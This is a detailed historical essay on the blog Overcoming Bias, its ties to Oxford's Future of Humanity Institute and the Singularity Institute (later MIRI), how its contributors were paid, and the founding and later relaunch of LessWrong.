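# Overcoming Bias and its ties to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute

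## The blog's beginnings and its tie to the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2008

Overcoming Bias is a blog about how people can bring their beliefs closer to the truth. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started it in November 2006. The name refers to cognitive bias, psychologists' term for systematic mistakes in human thinking, such as overconfidence. According to the blog's *About* page, a few dozen people wrote for it in the early years, but most posts came from Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog, though three co-bloggers joined him for a time in 2012 and 2013.

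Two research organisations had close ties to the blog. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed until the university closed it in 2024. The other was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a US nonprofit that incorporated in July 2000, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, and has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The Singularity Institute employed Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence. Hanson was a research associate at FHI, an unsalaried affiliation for scholars employed elsewhere.

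Many early readers took Overcoming Bias to be FHI's blog. Whether they were right depends on what kind of support counts. FHI's endorsement of the site, through its name or a link, is easy to document. FHI also gave the blog a little staff time by paying someone who wrote there, but it is doubtful that FHI paid the site's costs.

### FHI before the blog

Bostrom had been a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford since 2003. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the founding of FHI to June 2005, though the institute's first achievements report starts from November of that year. The money came from James Martin, a futurist whose gift to Oxford created the James Martin 21st Century School. The school, later renamed the Oxford Martin School, funded FHI directly until 2012, according to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

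The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was small. Anders Sandberg joined in January 2006 and later wrote its closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg (2024) recalls an initial term of three years, offices shared with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and only three salaried researchers besides the director. The budget for the year to November 2006 was £203,665. FHI's first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and staff felt strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. Sandberg also quotes a complaint that FHI lacked unrestricted money, so it had to seek academic grants and then do less relevant work to satisfy them. FHI therefore had little to spend on an American economist's blog, though it did have Oxford's name.

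FHI and Hanson also shared an interest, which gave them reason to talk whatever their formal arrangement was. When FHI was founded, Bostrom set out three lines of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about very large questions. The last was close to Hanson's subject. Hanson had been writing about disagreement since the 1990s, including a 2004 paper with the economist Tyler Cowen on whether people's disagreements are honest. In July 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord, a fellow philosopher, published a paper on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. In June 2007 FHI's Nicholas Shackel organised a conference on Bayesian approaches to agreement, that is, on when people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability should end up agreeing.

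### The opening, and what readers made of it

In his autobiography in Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson*, Hanson writes that getting tenure in 2005 allowed him to start blogging in November 2006, "about the same time" as he became a research associate at FHI. This doesn't establish which came first or whether either led to the other. His curriculum vitae on George Mason's website, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists the FHI title without a starting date. His short biography on the same site, also titled *Robin D. Hanson*, gives only the end of the appointment, which lasted until FHI closed.

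People who knew Hanson from his other work saw the blog as his. He was a pioneer of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events so that the prices serve as forecasts. Midas Oracle, a site that covered these markets, announced the launch in *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*. The notice said the blog would have 14 authors, five of them from prediction markets, and did not mention FHI. Hanson told the site that he preferred "forum" to "blog" because the contributors would mostly be talking to one another, and others could listen in or comment. The notice also told a teasing story of the blog's origin. In 2005 Hanson had polled his acquaintances about which project to take up next, and a book on disagreement narrowly beat one on prediction markets. Midas Oracle thought the poll was biased because Hanson had told people beforehand that he planned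 to write the disagreement book.

In the blog's opening statement, Hanson introduced the forum as "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University". This is the plainest endorsement on record, but a disclaimer lower down states that the views are those of individuals and that neither FHI nor Oxford endorses them. Authors kept their own copyright. Anyone who wanted to post had to send a link to a thoughtful essay to Hanson's address at George Mason University.

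The disclaimer may date from the blog's start or from a later revision. The statement containing it is undated, but it is probably "How To Join", which LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page lists as the first post, on 20 November 2006. The surviving copy has an "Added" note and lacks a word-order mistake that appears in quotations from that first week, so somebody revised it later.

Readers outside Hanson's circle mostly accepted the Oxford connection without question. Three days after the first post, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) described the blog as "part of" FHI. In March 2007, POSIWID's *Overcoming Bias* (2007) described it as "hosted by" the institute and raised the possibility that its preference for technical remedies owed something to James Martin's optimism about technology. A link beneath the opening statement on the blog itself also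 used the word "hosted". *Big Picture Questions for Humanity from ‘Overcoming Bias’* described the blog as "from" FHI and introduced it by quoting the institute's mission statement. As late as October 2008, nameandnature (2008) recommended "the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute" to friends, but spent most of the recommendation on Yudkowsky, who held no position at the institute.

These descriptions are good evidence of how the blog looked from outside but weak evidence of who ran it or paid for it, because readers could see only what was published on the blog. "Hosted" is inaccurate as a technical description. Rice's timeline of the rationality community links to an archived post from January 2009 whose address begins robinhanson.typepad.com. TypePad was a commercial blogging service, and the account was in Hanson's name.

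### The twenty-one contributors

An early snapshot of the blog, which Rice transcribes, lists 21 contributors, seven more than Midas Oracle had announced. They were Erik Angner, David Balan, Nick Bostrom, Lee Corbin, Hal Finney, Patri Friedman, Paul Gowder, Robin Hanson, Chris Hibbert, Mike Huemer, Guy Kahane, Peter McCluskey, David Pennock, Rebecca Roache, Anders Sandberg, Eric Schliesser, Nicholas Shackel, Carl Shulman, Justin Wolfers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Zitzewitz.

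Four of them held salaried FHI posts at the time or within weeks. Bostrom was the director. Sandberg had arrived in January 2006, and Roache joined the same year as a research fellow on the ethics of enhancement and new technology. Shackel became a research fellow in theoretical ethics in December, just after the blog opened. Hanson also had an FHI title, as an associate. Kahane's status is less clear. Rice twice describes him as FHI's when mentioning books he edited, but lists no appointment for him, although the timeline is meant to include every research fellow. The other 15 had no FHI post at the time, though a few contributors later took jobs at one of the two institutes.

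The four people from FHI made up nearly all of the institute, though only a modest share of the 21 names on the blog's list. Rice records only one other research fellow who had joined by the end of 2006, Rafaela Hillerbrand, who is not on the list. At least four more names came from Hanson's work on prediction markets. His curriculum vitae lists Pennock, Hibbert, Wolfers and Zitzewitz as co-authors of his papers on the subject.

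People listed in the sidebar were not obliged to write. The LessWrong Wiki page gives the authors and dates of 48 posts from the first 25 days, which break down as follows.

| Author | Posts, 20 November to 14 December 2006 | Post at FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 24 | Research associate, no salary |
| Hal Finney | 9 | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 5 | None |
| Peter McCluskey | 3 | None |
| Nick Bostrom | 2 | Director |
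| Guy Kahane | 2 | Unclear |
| Nicholas Shackel | 1 | Research fellow from December 2006 |
| Paul Gowder | 1 | None |
| Adrian Tschoegl | 1 | None |

Hanson wrote half of the posts. FHI's salaried staff wrote three, or five counting Kahane, and Sandberg and Roache wrote none. Tschoegl was not among the 21 listed, so the list was still changing.

### Bostrom's posts

Bostrom's contribution was small, but he helped set the terms of discussion. His first post, on 21 November, was about proverbs that contradict each other. He suggested that each may still warn against a real kind of failure, since errors that cancel out across a group can remain in individuals. Four days later he tried to define the blog's subject, proposing that a bias is a non-rational factor that systematically pushes a person's beliefs on some matter in one direction. The next day Hanson argued for a more practical definition,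 "cheaply avoidable error", and Yudkowsky preferred to start from observed patterns of error, because there are too many ways of being wrong for one definition to cover. Hanson's definition, unlike Bostrom's, excludes biases that are too hard to correct.

He kept writing. By late 2007 eight people had made ten or more contributions: Stuart Armstrong, David Balan, Bostrom, Finney, the statistician Andrew Gelman, Hanson, James Miller and Yudkowsky. Of these, only Bostrom was then on FHI's payroll.

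Bostrom's best-known post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), appeared a little later, on 1 January 2009. It proposed the "parliamentary model" for deciding how to act when one does not know which moral theory is right. One imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability one gives it, lets the delegates bargain and vote, and does what the parliament decides. Bostrom gave the example of a person who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism. This person would live mostly selfishly but might give some income to research on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), because the utilitarian delegates would trade away nearly everything else to get that.

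Bostrom presented this as work in progress with Ord. He called it "a kind of metaphor", said that it was not literally correct, and asked readers for something better. The post drew 71 comments. Newberry and Ord date Bostrom's original suggestion to 2006 and treat the blog post as its brief, informal first presentation. Their technical report, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), was the first formal presentation, and FHI issued it twelve years after the post. FHI's staff felt they had to write papers in an approved academic form, so Bostrom, its director, benefited from the connection to a blog where he could publish an unfinished idea and get responses.

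### Money

According to the disclaimers on its About page, Overcoming Bias lists several organisations as "supporting" it because its writers are affiliated with them, not because they fund it. By the same account, none of them "have paid us to blog", none necessarily endorses the views on the blog, and the blog has never sold advertising.

The present text cannot be treated as a statement from 2006, because it mentions Hanson's return to solo blogging in 2013. When the wording about "supporting" organisations first appeared is not established. It is also unclear whom "us" covers. The claim fits everything else known about Hanson's position at FHI, but it is less clear that it applies to every earlier contributor, especially Yudkowsky, who earned his living from the Singularity Institute while he posted. Bostrom and Shackel also had salaries and may have spent some of their paid hours on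 their posts. That would count as a small amount of FHI staff time, but nothing indicates that FHI assigned anyone to the blog.

Rice comes closest to saying that FHI gave the blog more than its name. He writes that the blog "seems to have received support from FHI in the beginning", citing FHI's updates page and achievements report, both from July 2007, but he does not say what the support consisted of. No payment from FHI for the blog's hosting, its software or Hanson's time is documented. Somebody presumably paid TypePad's fee, which would have been small, and either FHI or Hanson could have covered it without leaving much trace.

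### FHI's account of the blog

FHI claimed some credit for the blog. In the final report, Sandberg writes that the institute "engaged in significant outreach" alongside its academic research, and he lists the start of Overcoming Bias as the first example. He adds that the blog was for many years a forum on rationality and the study of the future, and that LessWrong grew out of it. For the blog's beginnings he cites the same 2007 updates page as Rice, so FHI was already listing the blog in its own news within eight months of the first post.

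Sandberg's description of the blog as FHI outreach is fair if outreach means work by people with an FHI affiliation. He also counts the Lighthill Risk Network, which Peter Taylor, another research associate, started to bring scientific expertise to insurers, but in that case he names an FHI research programme as a partner. For the blog's launch he mentions only Hanson and Hanson's title, and no programme, budget or member of staff. Sandberg was on the blog's first list of contributors, and he warns at the start of his history that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

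The blog was a sideline by FHI's own measures. For November 2005 to July 2007, which included the blog's first eight months, the institute counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books.

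## Yudkowsky's work for the Singularity Institute on the blog, 2006 to 2008

The Singularity Institute's tie to Overcoming Bias was through one employee, Yudkowsky. The institute paid his salary while he and Hanson were writing most of the posts, though nothing suggests that it paid for the site. Readers saw FHI's name on the blog, but the Singularity Institute supplied far more staff time than FHI did. Yudkowsky was a large share of the institute's staff, since it paid only three salaries in 2008 and 2009, according to *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a donor's comparison from 2011.

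### Yudkowsky's post and pay

Yudkowsky had founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and he worked there as a research fellow. US nonprofits report their officers' pay to the tax authorities each year on Form 990. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of these filings, gives extracted figures only from 2010 onward and offers the older forms as downloads. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), by a LessWrong reader unaffiliated with the institute, goes through the forms for 2002 to 2009 and is the most convenient guide to the filings from the blog's early years.

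From 2002 to 2005 the institute gave Yudkowsky grants for AI research. From 2006, the year the blog opened, it reported paying him a salary instead. The reader calculated that this salary rose by 20% in 2008 and by another 7.8% in 2009, when the form listed it as $95,550. Yudkowsky reported working 60 hours a week.

Yudkowsky thought the 2009 figure was too high. In the revised version of the digest, *SIAI* (2011), he explains that the payroll company paid his first month's salary for 2010 in the 2009 tax year, and that his real salary was roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. The reported 7.8% increase fits this explanation, since a thirteenth month's pay would raise a constant salary by 8.3%. Working backwards from $95,550 gives salaries of about $88,000 in 2008 and $74,000 in 2007, or roughly $160,000 over the two full calendar years of the group blog. He had other work too, so this is the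 most the institute could have spent on his time for the blog in those years.

### A million words

Yudkowsky counted 40,965 words in his posts for November 2007, excluding comments. MIRI says he wrote several hundred essays for the blogs between 2006 and 2009. Many of them belong to the Sequences, his linked series on reasoning and AI, which *SIAI vs. FHI achievements* estimates at about a million words. The comparison dates the Sequences to 2008–2010, which is too late. Yudkowsky was posting from November 2006, and he finished the series in April 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A million words over those 29 months averages about 34,000 a month, so his November 2007 total was somewhat above average.

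He also helped run the site. In December 2007 he announced a new welcome page and a shorter list of contributors, limited to people with at least three posts, and passed on a fix for a login problem. He had found a restaurant near San Francisco for a readers' meeting, which he hoped to hold in mid-January. One of his essays had just reached the top of Reddit, a link-sharing site, and he discussed how often the blog should let political posts do the same.

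The institute started its own blog in 2007, but Yudkowsky hardly used it. In *Penguicon & Blook*, a post from spring 2008, he called it "currently fairly defunct". He was planning a book based on his posts and expected to spend at least two more months on rationality. After that he wanted to write at length on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. He planned to post those essays either on the institute's blog or on Overcoming Bias, "if the readers really want that".

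Readers disagreed about where the essays should appear. One wanted them on Overcoming Bias rather than "at a defunct blog". Another preferred the institute's blog or a new one, so that nobody would connect the material on probability with "a perceived fringe ideology". But Overcoming Bias had the audience, and Yudkowsky opened the same post by celebrating its millionth visit. By November 2008 he was arguing about self-improving AI on Overcoming Bias, which many people took to be Oxford's blog.

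Yudkowsky put the choice to his readers and did not mention needing permission from anyone at the institute. He seems to have been free to choose where he published, which is relevant to whether the blogging was the institute's or his own.

### Whether blogging was part of the job

The institute's plans from the time give little indication that Yudkowsky's blogging was part of his work for it. On its tax forms for 2007 to 2009, the institute gave its mission as developing safe AI and fostering a research community around it, with no mention of teaching people to reason. An internal planning draft dated 9 January 2008 lists Yudkowsky as a research fellow and includes a community blog of the institute's own among the outreach projects. The draft does not mention Overcoming Bias, although he had posted about 41,000 words there two months earlier.

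The idea behind the essays was older than the blog and came out of Yudkowsky's work for the institute. In an April 2003 update on the institute's affairs, he wrote that he hoped to produce a book on rationality that would attract the programmers the institute needed. Timelines presumes that the planned book became the Sequences. Tom McCabe, who co-wrote a conference paper with institute researchers in 2009, commented under the spring 2008 post that "pretty much everyone involved with SIAI" already knew about the Overcoming Bias essays, and there is no sign that anyone objected.

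The institute's tax form for 2009 is the best evidence that it regarded the essays as its own work. The form lists the completed Sequences, at a cost of $83,934, as a programme accomplishment alongside the annual Singularity Summit and a visiting fellows programme. *SIAI Fundraising*, compiled by a reader, at first treated this as an extra payment to Yudkowsky. He replied that he had received only his standard salary and guessed that it "must've been put down as payment for the Sequences", but said he didn't really know.

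The figure is too large to be a measured cost of writing posts in 2009, because Yudkowsky finished the series in April. Whoever filled in the form probably assigned most or all of a year's salary to the essays and the book he was making from them. The figure also covers a year when he was moving to LessWrong, so the institute may have accounted for his time differently in 2007. Still, most of the series the institute claimed had appeared on Overcoming Bias.

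The institute went on treating the material as staff work. In February 2011 its staff said Yudkowsky was busy turning the Sequences into two books, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-making organisation. MIRI now describes his posts from 2006 to 2012 as part of "his field-building efforts", but this is a later judgement, and MIRI has an interest in taking credit for them. Most likely, the institute let Yudkowsky blog on its time and adopted the results once they looked valuable.

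### The claim that nobody paid

This appears to conflict with the blog's disclaimer that none of its supporting organisations "have paid us to blog". If the disclaimer covers Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, whether it is true depends on what counts as being paid to blog.

Yudkowsky was not paid to blog, in the sense of receiving money in return for posts. The institute was supporting him four years before Overcoming Bias existed, and his salary continued after he left the blog. He denied getting anything extra for the Sequences. Nobody is known to have set him a quota or a subject, and he could apparently have stopped posting and kept his job. Hanson was in a similar position, since his university paid him whether or not he blogged.

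Yudkowsky was paid to blog in the sense that he drew a salary for hours he spent blogging. Few people could write 41,000 words a month for long alongside another full-time job, and he reported only one job. The institute's entry for the Sequences on the 2009 form is also hard to reconcile with their being a hobby. People who donated to the institute in 2007 were in effect helping to pay for posts on Overcoming Bias, whether or not they knew it.

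Hanson most likely meant only that no sponsor was buying opinions, and nothing contradicts that. But the disclaimer would mislead anyone who read it as an account of who paid for the blog's contents.

### Links between the institutes before the blog

People at the two institutes knew one another before Overcoming Bias opened. In May 2006 the Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, where Bostrom spoke on existential risks and AI. IEET, a think tank, later publicised the transcript in *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007).

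By the end of that August, Yudkowsky had drafted a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. The draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), carries the Singularity Institute's name and predates the blog's first post by less than three months. Yudkowsky wrote that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember a human extinction, so they may underrate its risk. People also find a detailed story more plausible than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. He argued that this draws attention to a few vivid disasters when extinction could come about in many ways, including ways nobody has thought of. The chapter reads almost like a plan for his blogging. He also wrote a chapter on AI for the same book.

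The Singularity Institute also counted Bostrom as an adviser. The planning draft of January 2008 lists him, with his FHI affiliation, among eight advisers. The draft is marked as subject to change, but its listing of another adviser, the investor Peter Thiel, looks correct, since he had joined the board of advisers in February 2006. It is unclear when Bostrom became an adviser or how much advice he gave.

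Yudkowsky's involvement with FHI continued in 2008, when FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks and Oxford University Press published the book. Sandberg names Yudkowsky among the speakers and calls the conference a milestone in building an academic community around such risks. AI was one of several topics. Yudkowsky therefore had his own connection to Bostrom, through a book and a shared subject. He did not need an agreement between the institutes to write on a blog that carried FHI's name, and no such agreement has come to light.

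### The debate with Hanson

In November and December 2008 Hanson, the chief editor of Overcoming Bias, argued at length on the site against the institute's central thesis. The exchange is known as the AI-Foom debate. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. If the institute's staff time had given it any influence over the blog, one would expect to see it in these months.

Yudkowsky held that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to make the next, and might quickly go from modest ability to far beyond human level. A single project could then become more powerful than everyone else. The builders would have to get the AI's goals right in advance. For this reason, the institute's main approach, set out in MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was to promote AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable as it improved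 itself.

Hanson thought that powerful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. Rivals also copy what leaks out, so he thought one small team, of people or machines, was unlikely to get ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who invented the mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. The team had a long head start but did not take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why a team of AIs should do better. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how fast a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, and that this explains why human brains came to dominate the planet while Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied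 that he did not see why AIs would have more of this advantage than human teams with tools, and much of the disagreement was about that point.

The argument was blunt, but Hanson made changes in response. When he used "friendly" to mean not dominating one's competitors, Yudkowsky complained that this suggested "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. He also added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list of factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead.

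The debate is good evidence that the Singularity Institute did not control the blog, but weaker evidence that Yudkowsky himself was independent, because he defended his employer's position. He had largely worked out that position himself, though, so his salary may not have influenced his defense of it.

In September 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, published the exchange as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The title page lists Hanson's FHI affiliation next to Yudkowsky's post at MIRI. Hanson, MIRI's critic, wrote more of the 55 chapters before the postscript than Yudkowsky did. Two others are guest posts by Carl Shulman, and one is by the economist James Miller. The postscript adds two later pieces by Hanson on the dispute and a transcript of his in-person debate with Yudkowsky in 2011. The book ends with a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky that runs about 150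 pages.

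## The founding of LessWrong and who backed it, 2008 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Hanson decided to write less shortly before they began the AI-Foom debate about self-improving AI. On 17 November 2008 Yudkowsky told readers that Hanson would cut back after the debate. Yudkowsky was behind schedule on other work and meant to stop posting daily. The two wrote most of the blog, so someone had to decide what to do with it.

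Yudkowsky saw three options for Overcoming Bias, which was getting over a quarter of a million pageviews a month. The first was to find about seven authors who could each write one good post a week. The second was to open a community site where anyone could post, readers voted, and the editors picked the best posts for a front page. The third was to close the blog to new posts and keep the archive online. Yudkowsky felt that launching an online community of rationalists was premature, but he wanted to try. The blog's most popular post was a reader's story about a professor who slipped one false statement into each lecture, which suggested that other readers might have something to offer. He favoured keeping Overcoming Bias going with fewer posts and trying a community site as well.

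In the same post he wrote that FHI and the Singularity Institute had both "volunteered to provide funding if necessary", so the new site did not have to run on free software. He didn't say how much money was offered or who at either institute had made the offer.

Most of the readers who replied were content with fewer posts, and several admitted they couldn't keep up anyway. They were more doubtful about a community site. One called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" and questioned whether it was worth remaking without them. Others expected voting to reward groupthink, as they thought it had on Reddit and a similar site, Digg. One reader pointed out that Reddit's code was now open source, and Yudkowsky later built the site on it.

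### From shared front page to sister site

Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the registration of lesswrong.com to 10 December 2008. On 27 January 2009, Yudkowsky announced a plan that would have kept LessWrong closely tied to Overcoming Bias. Every post would appear first on LessWrong, where readers would vote on it. The chief editors would promote the posts they approved to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page. Because Google penalised duplicate pages, a promoted post would move to the blog with its comments. Yudkowsky thought the work would take another week or two.

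Yudkowsky wrote that "we (Robin/Eliezer/Nick)" might split Overcoming Bias off again if readers did not supply good posts. "Nick" is almost certainly Bostrom. A less enthusiastic comment, apparently by Hanson, described LessWrong as a site that Yudkowsky was developing and made further promotion of posts depend on their quality and relevance.

Bostrom's place among the three is the best evidence that FHI's director had a say in how the blog was run. It suggests more involvement than the name and link that readers could see. But he had also written for the blog since its first week, and nothing indicates whether he was speaking for the institute or as one of the blog's authors.

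LessWrong opened for testing in late February. In *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias that he, Hanson and "Nick" had revised some of the plans, but he did not explain how or why. At first only administrators could post, but from 5 March anyone whose comments had earned 20 upvotes could too.

By then the shared front page was gone. The front page of Overcoming Bias (2009), as archived on 7 March, describes LessWrong as a "sister site". Each site displayed the other's five latest posts in its sidebar, and Yudkowsky told readers not to expect regular summaries beyond that. Hanson's reservations about quality may have contributed to the change, though sidebar lists also took much less work than moving posts from one site to the other.

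Hanson still helped the new site get started. He was an administrator who could let newcomers post, and he wrote some of its first articles. One of them, "Rational Me or We?", was the second-highest scoring article when Yudkowsky wrote *Progress Report* (2009). LessWrong then had 12,428 comments and 113 articles, 100 of which had appeared since 5 March. Yudkowsky concluded that having to go through an editor had put off far more contributors than he had realised. But one commenter still preferred Overcoming Bias, because finding equally good posts on LessWrong meant sifting through a lot of mediocre ones.

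Yudkowsky's old Overcoming Bias posts moved to LessWrong too. *Are good blogs driven by author personalities or by well drilled topics*, published on Midas Oracle, the prediction-market site that had announced Overcoming Bias in 2006, noted that links to his posts now led to LessWrong. Four posts from 2007 by the economist Justin Wolfers stayed on what had become Hanson's personal blog. The redirects were probably worth more to LessWrong than any money either institute might have given it, because they brought it hundreds of finished essays and whatever traffic still came through the old links.

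### Whether the institutes paid

There is no record that either institute paid for LessWrong's launch. The offer was for funding "if necessary", and much of the need went away. Reddit's code was free, and *Progress Report* asked for volunteer programmers who could spare a day or two. A company called Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site. It is unknown whether Trike charged for this and, if so, whom.

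Both institutes could have afforded a modest website. *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, the donor's 2011 comparison, gives the Singularity Institute's revenue as $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. For FHI, it uses a commenter's estimate of about $711,000 for October 2008 to September 2009. FHI's annual report said that about half its budget came from the James Martin 21st Century School and half from philanthropists, so the commenter, David Althaus, doubled the listed donations of about £231,000. The figures give a sense of scale, but they compare a rough estimate of FHI's budget with the Singularity Institute's revenue.

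Althaus also noticed that FHI had apparently spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget for the year to November 2007, the first year of Overcoming Bias, though he said he might be misreading the tables. If he read them correctly, FHI had money to spare when the blog was new, so a lack of money may not explain why there is no trace of FHI paying for anything on the blog. But in 2012, FHI staff told a LessWrong user that they wanted to do more public outreach and that the usual academic grants were unlikely to cover it.

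The Singularity Institute's tax filings do not establish whether it paid for LessWrong's hosting or software. *SIAI*, an outside reader's review of the filings, calls the institute the site's founder and lists LessWrong among its milestones for 2009, but identifies no such payment. A small one could be hidden in the forms' broad categories, and the reviewer urged the institute to itemise its programme costs. The $83,934 that the 2009 form attributes to the Sequences was apparently Yudkowsky's ordinary salary, judging by his comments on *SIAI Fundraising*, so it is evidence of staff time rather than of money for the site.

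The institute did eventually follow through on its 2008 offer with some financial support. The LessWrong Wiki's *Administration* page, an undated list from about 2017, includes the entry "Financial support: MIRI" and names Trike as the host. The page doesn't specify how much MIRI gave, what the money was for or when the support began. No comparable record has turned up for FHI.

### The changing credit lines

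The surviving text of LessWrong's first About page, *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), describes the site as "brought to you by" FHI and adds that neither FHI nor Oxford necessarily endorses the views on it. It does not mention the Singularity Institute, which employed the site's founder, Yudkowsky.

The page is dated 23 February 2009, but somebody edited it later, since it describes a wiki that Rice dates to 12 March. No archived copy has surfaced that dates the credit line. The line probably goes back to the launch, because its wording closely follows the opening statement of Overcoming Bias, including the disclaimer and the rule that authors keep their copyright. Yudkowsky seems to have carried the old blog's notice over to the new site. If so, the line is weak evidence that FHI did anything new for LessWrong in 2009.

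*Futurists blogging about thinking*, a blog post from 21 December 2011, quotes the site's description of LessWrong as "associated with" both FHI and the Singularity Institute, "where Yudkowsky is a senior researcher". "Associated with" is vaguer than "brought to you by" but more accurate.

A 2012 LessWrong post about donating to FHI described the institute as one of three organisations "co-sponsoring" the site but did not name the others. One was surely the Singularity Institute. The third was probably Trike Apps, since a version of the About page thanks exactly three organisations: FHI, the Singularity Institute and Trike. The other candidate is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that took over the Singularity Institute's interest in teaching people to reason. But CFAR only acquired its name in May 2012, and no credit line from that time links it to the site.

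A later version of LessWrong's old *About Less Wrong*, written after mid-2016, no longer lists any sponsors. It leaves out FHI, lists Bostrom among friends of the site who have blogs or web pages, and names MIRI among organisations that "spun off from the community". That is backwards, since MIRI was founded nine years before LessWrong and was paying Yudkowsky when he started the site.

### Whose achievement LessWrong was

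Credit mattered to donors, who wanted to know what each institute had done with its money. Kaj Sotala wrote *SIAI vs. FHI achievements* in September 2011 to decide which institute made better use of his donations. He described LessWrong, which had received over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010, as a collaboration for which both institutes claimed credit. He credited it to the Singularity Institute because the site was largely Yudkowsky's creation and Sotala was unsure what FHI had contributed.

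Sotala found FHI's record, with 22 highlighted journal articles and some 100 media appearances, "a lot more impressive overall" than the Singularity Institute's.

Carl Shulman answered the question about FHI in a comment. He wrote that its contribution was "primarily endorsement, a link, and Robin Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias", and added that Hanson was an unpaid research associate. Shulman was on the blog's first list of contributors and had since written papers for the Singularity Institute. His work for the institute gave him a reason to play down FHI's part, but the surviving evidence mostly supports his account.

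His list, though, leaves out Bostrom's own posts, Bostrom's part in planning the two sites, and the offer of funding. On the other hand, it is generous to credit FHI with Hanson's posts, since he was only an unsalaried associate.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the Singularity Institute, said in the same discussion that the two organisations complemented each other. In his view, FHI had Oxford's credibility and produced peer-reviewed papers, while the Singularity Institute was free to do odd things that worked, such as LessWrong and the Sequences.

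A year later, with Muehlhauser as executive director, the Singularity Institute made the claim officially. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists LessWrong and the Singularity Summit among the programmes through which the institute had spent 12 years building a movement. The institute had also recently improved more than 120 pages of the LessWrong wiki, and Muehlhauser and its research team had compiled over 50 examples of original research from the site.

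In the same newsletter, the institute announced that it was turning away from this kind of work. It had sold the Summit, CFAR had taken over the rationality training, and starting in 2013 the institute would spend a much larger share of its funds on research.

### The relaunch and the rights MIRI kept

LessWrong was in decline by the mid-2010s. The wiki's *Administration* page lists Yudkowsky as "Departed Spiritual leader". According to LessWrong's team page, several attempts to revive the site failed partly because nobody had the authority to make sweeping changes. Users eventually gave that authority to Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver and had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work for MIRI. Graves was not a web developer, and Oliver Habryka, Raymond Arnold and Ben Pace did most of the building.

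Habryka later recalled that MIRI had wanted to turn LessWrong into a read-only archive, and that he had offered to try to revive it instead. He is not a neutral witness, but the announcement from the time fits his account. Graves wrote in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* that the rebuilt site would open for public testing on 20 September 2017 at lesserwrong.com. Users with more than 1,000 karma points, the site's score of upvotes, would then vote on whether it should replace the old one. If they refused, LessWrong would probably become an archive. When the vote came, one commenter on *Leaving beta voting on moving to LessWrong.com* wanted the tools for organising local meetings to work first, because those meetings brought in most newcomers. The new site won the vote and took over the old address in March 2018.

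The new team was legally part of CFAR at first, though it made its own decisions. According to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, the site's parent organisation has been Lightcone Infrastructure since October 2021. Habryka leads it. Neither of the original backers funded it. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given LessWrong and Lightcone more than $2.3 million, the Future Fund had added $2 million, and Open Philanthropy had contributed $760,000. The total, about $5 million, was several times either institute's annual budget when LessWrong began.

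MIRI still owns the lesswrong.com domain, according to LessWrong's team page. The wiki's older list names the owner as "elo", then the community administrator, but it also lists elo as the owner of many other site assets, including the discussion forums. "Owner" there probably means the person in charge, so the team page is the better source.

MIRI also holds the licence to the site's contents, according to a user who read the legal documents. Authors keep their copyright and license their writing to MIRI for use on LessWrong. In a serious dispute, MIRI could therefore take the name and the archive to another team. The user thought MIRI would also have to rebuild or license the software, but the current team has made its code open source, so this may be easier than it sounds.

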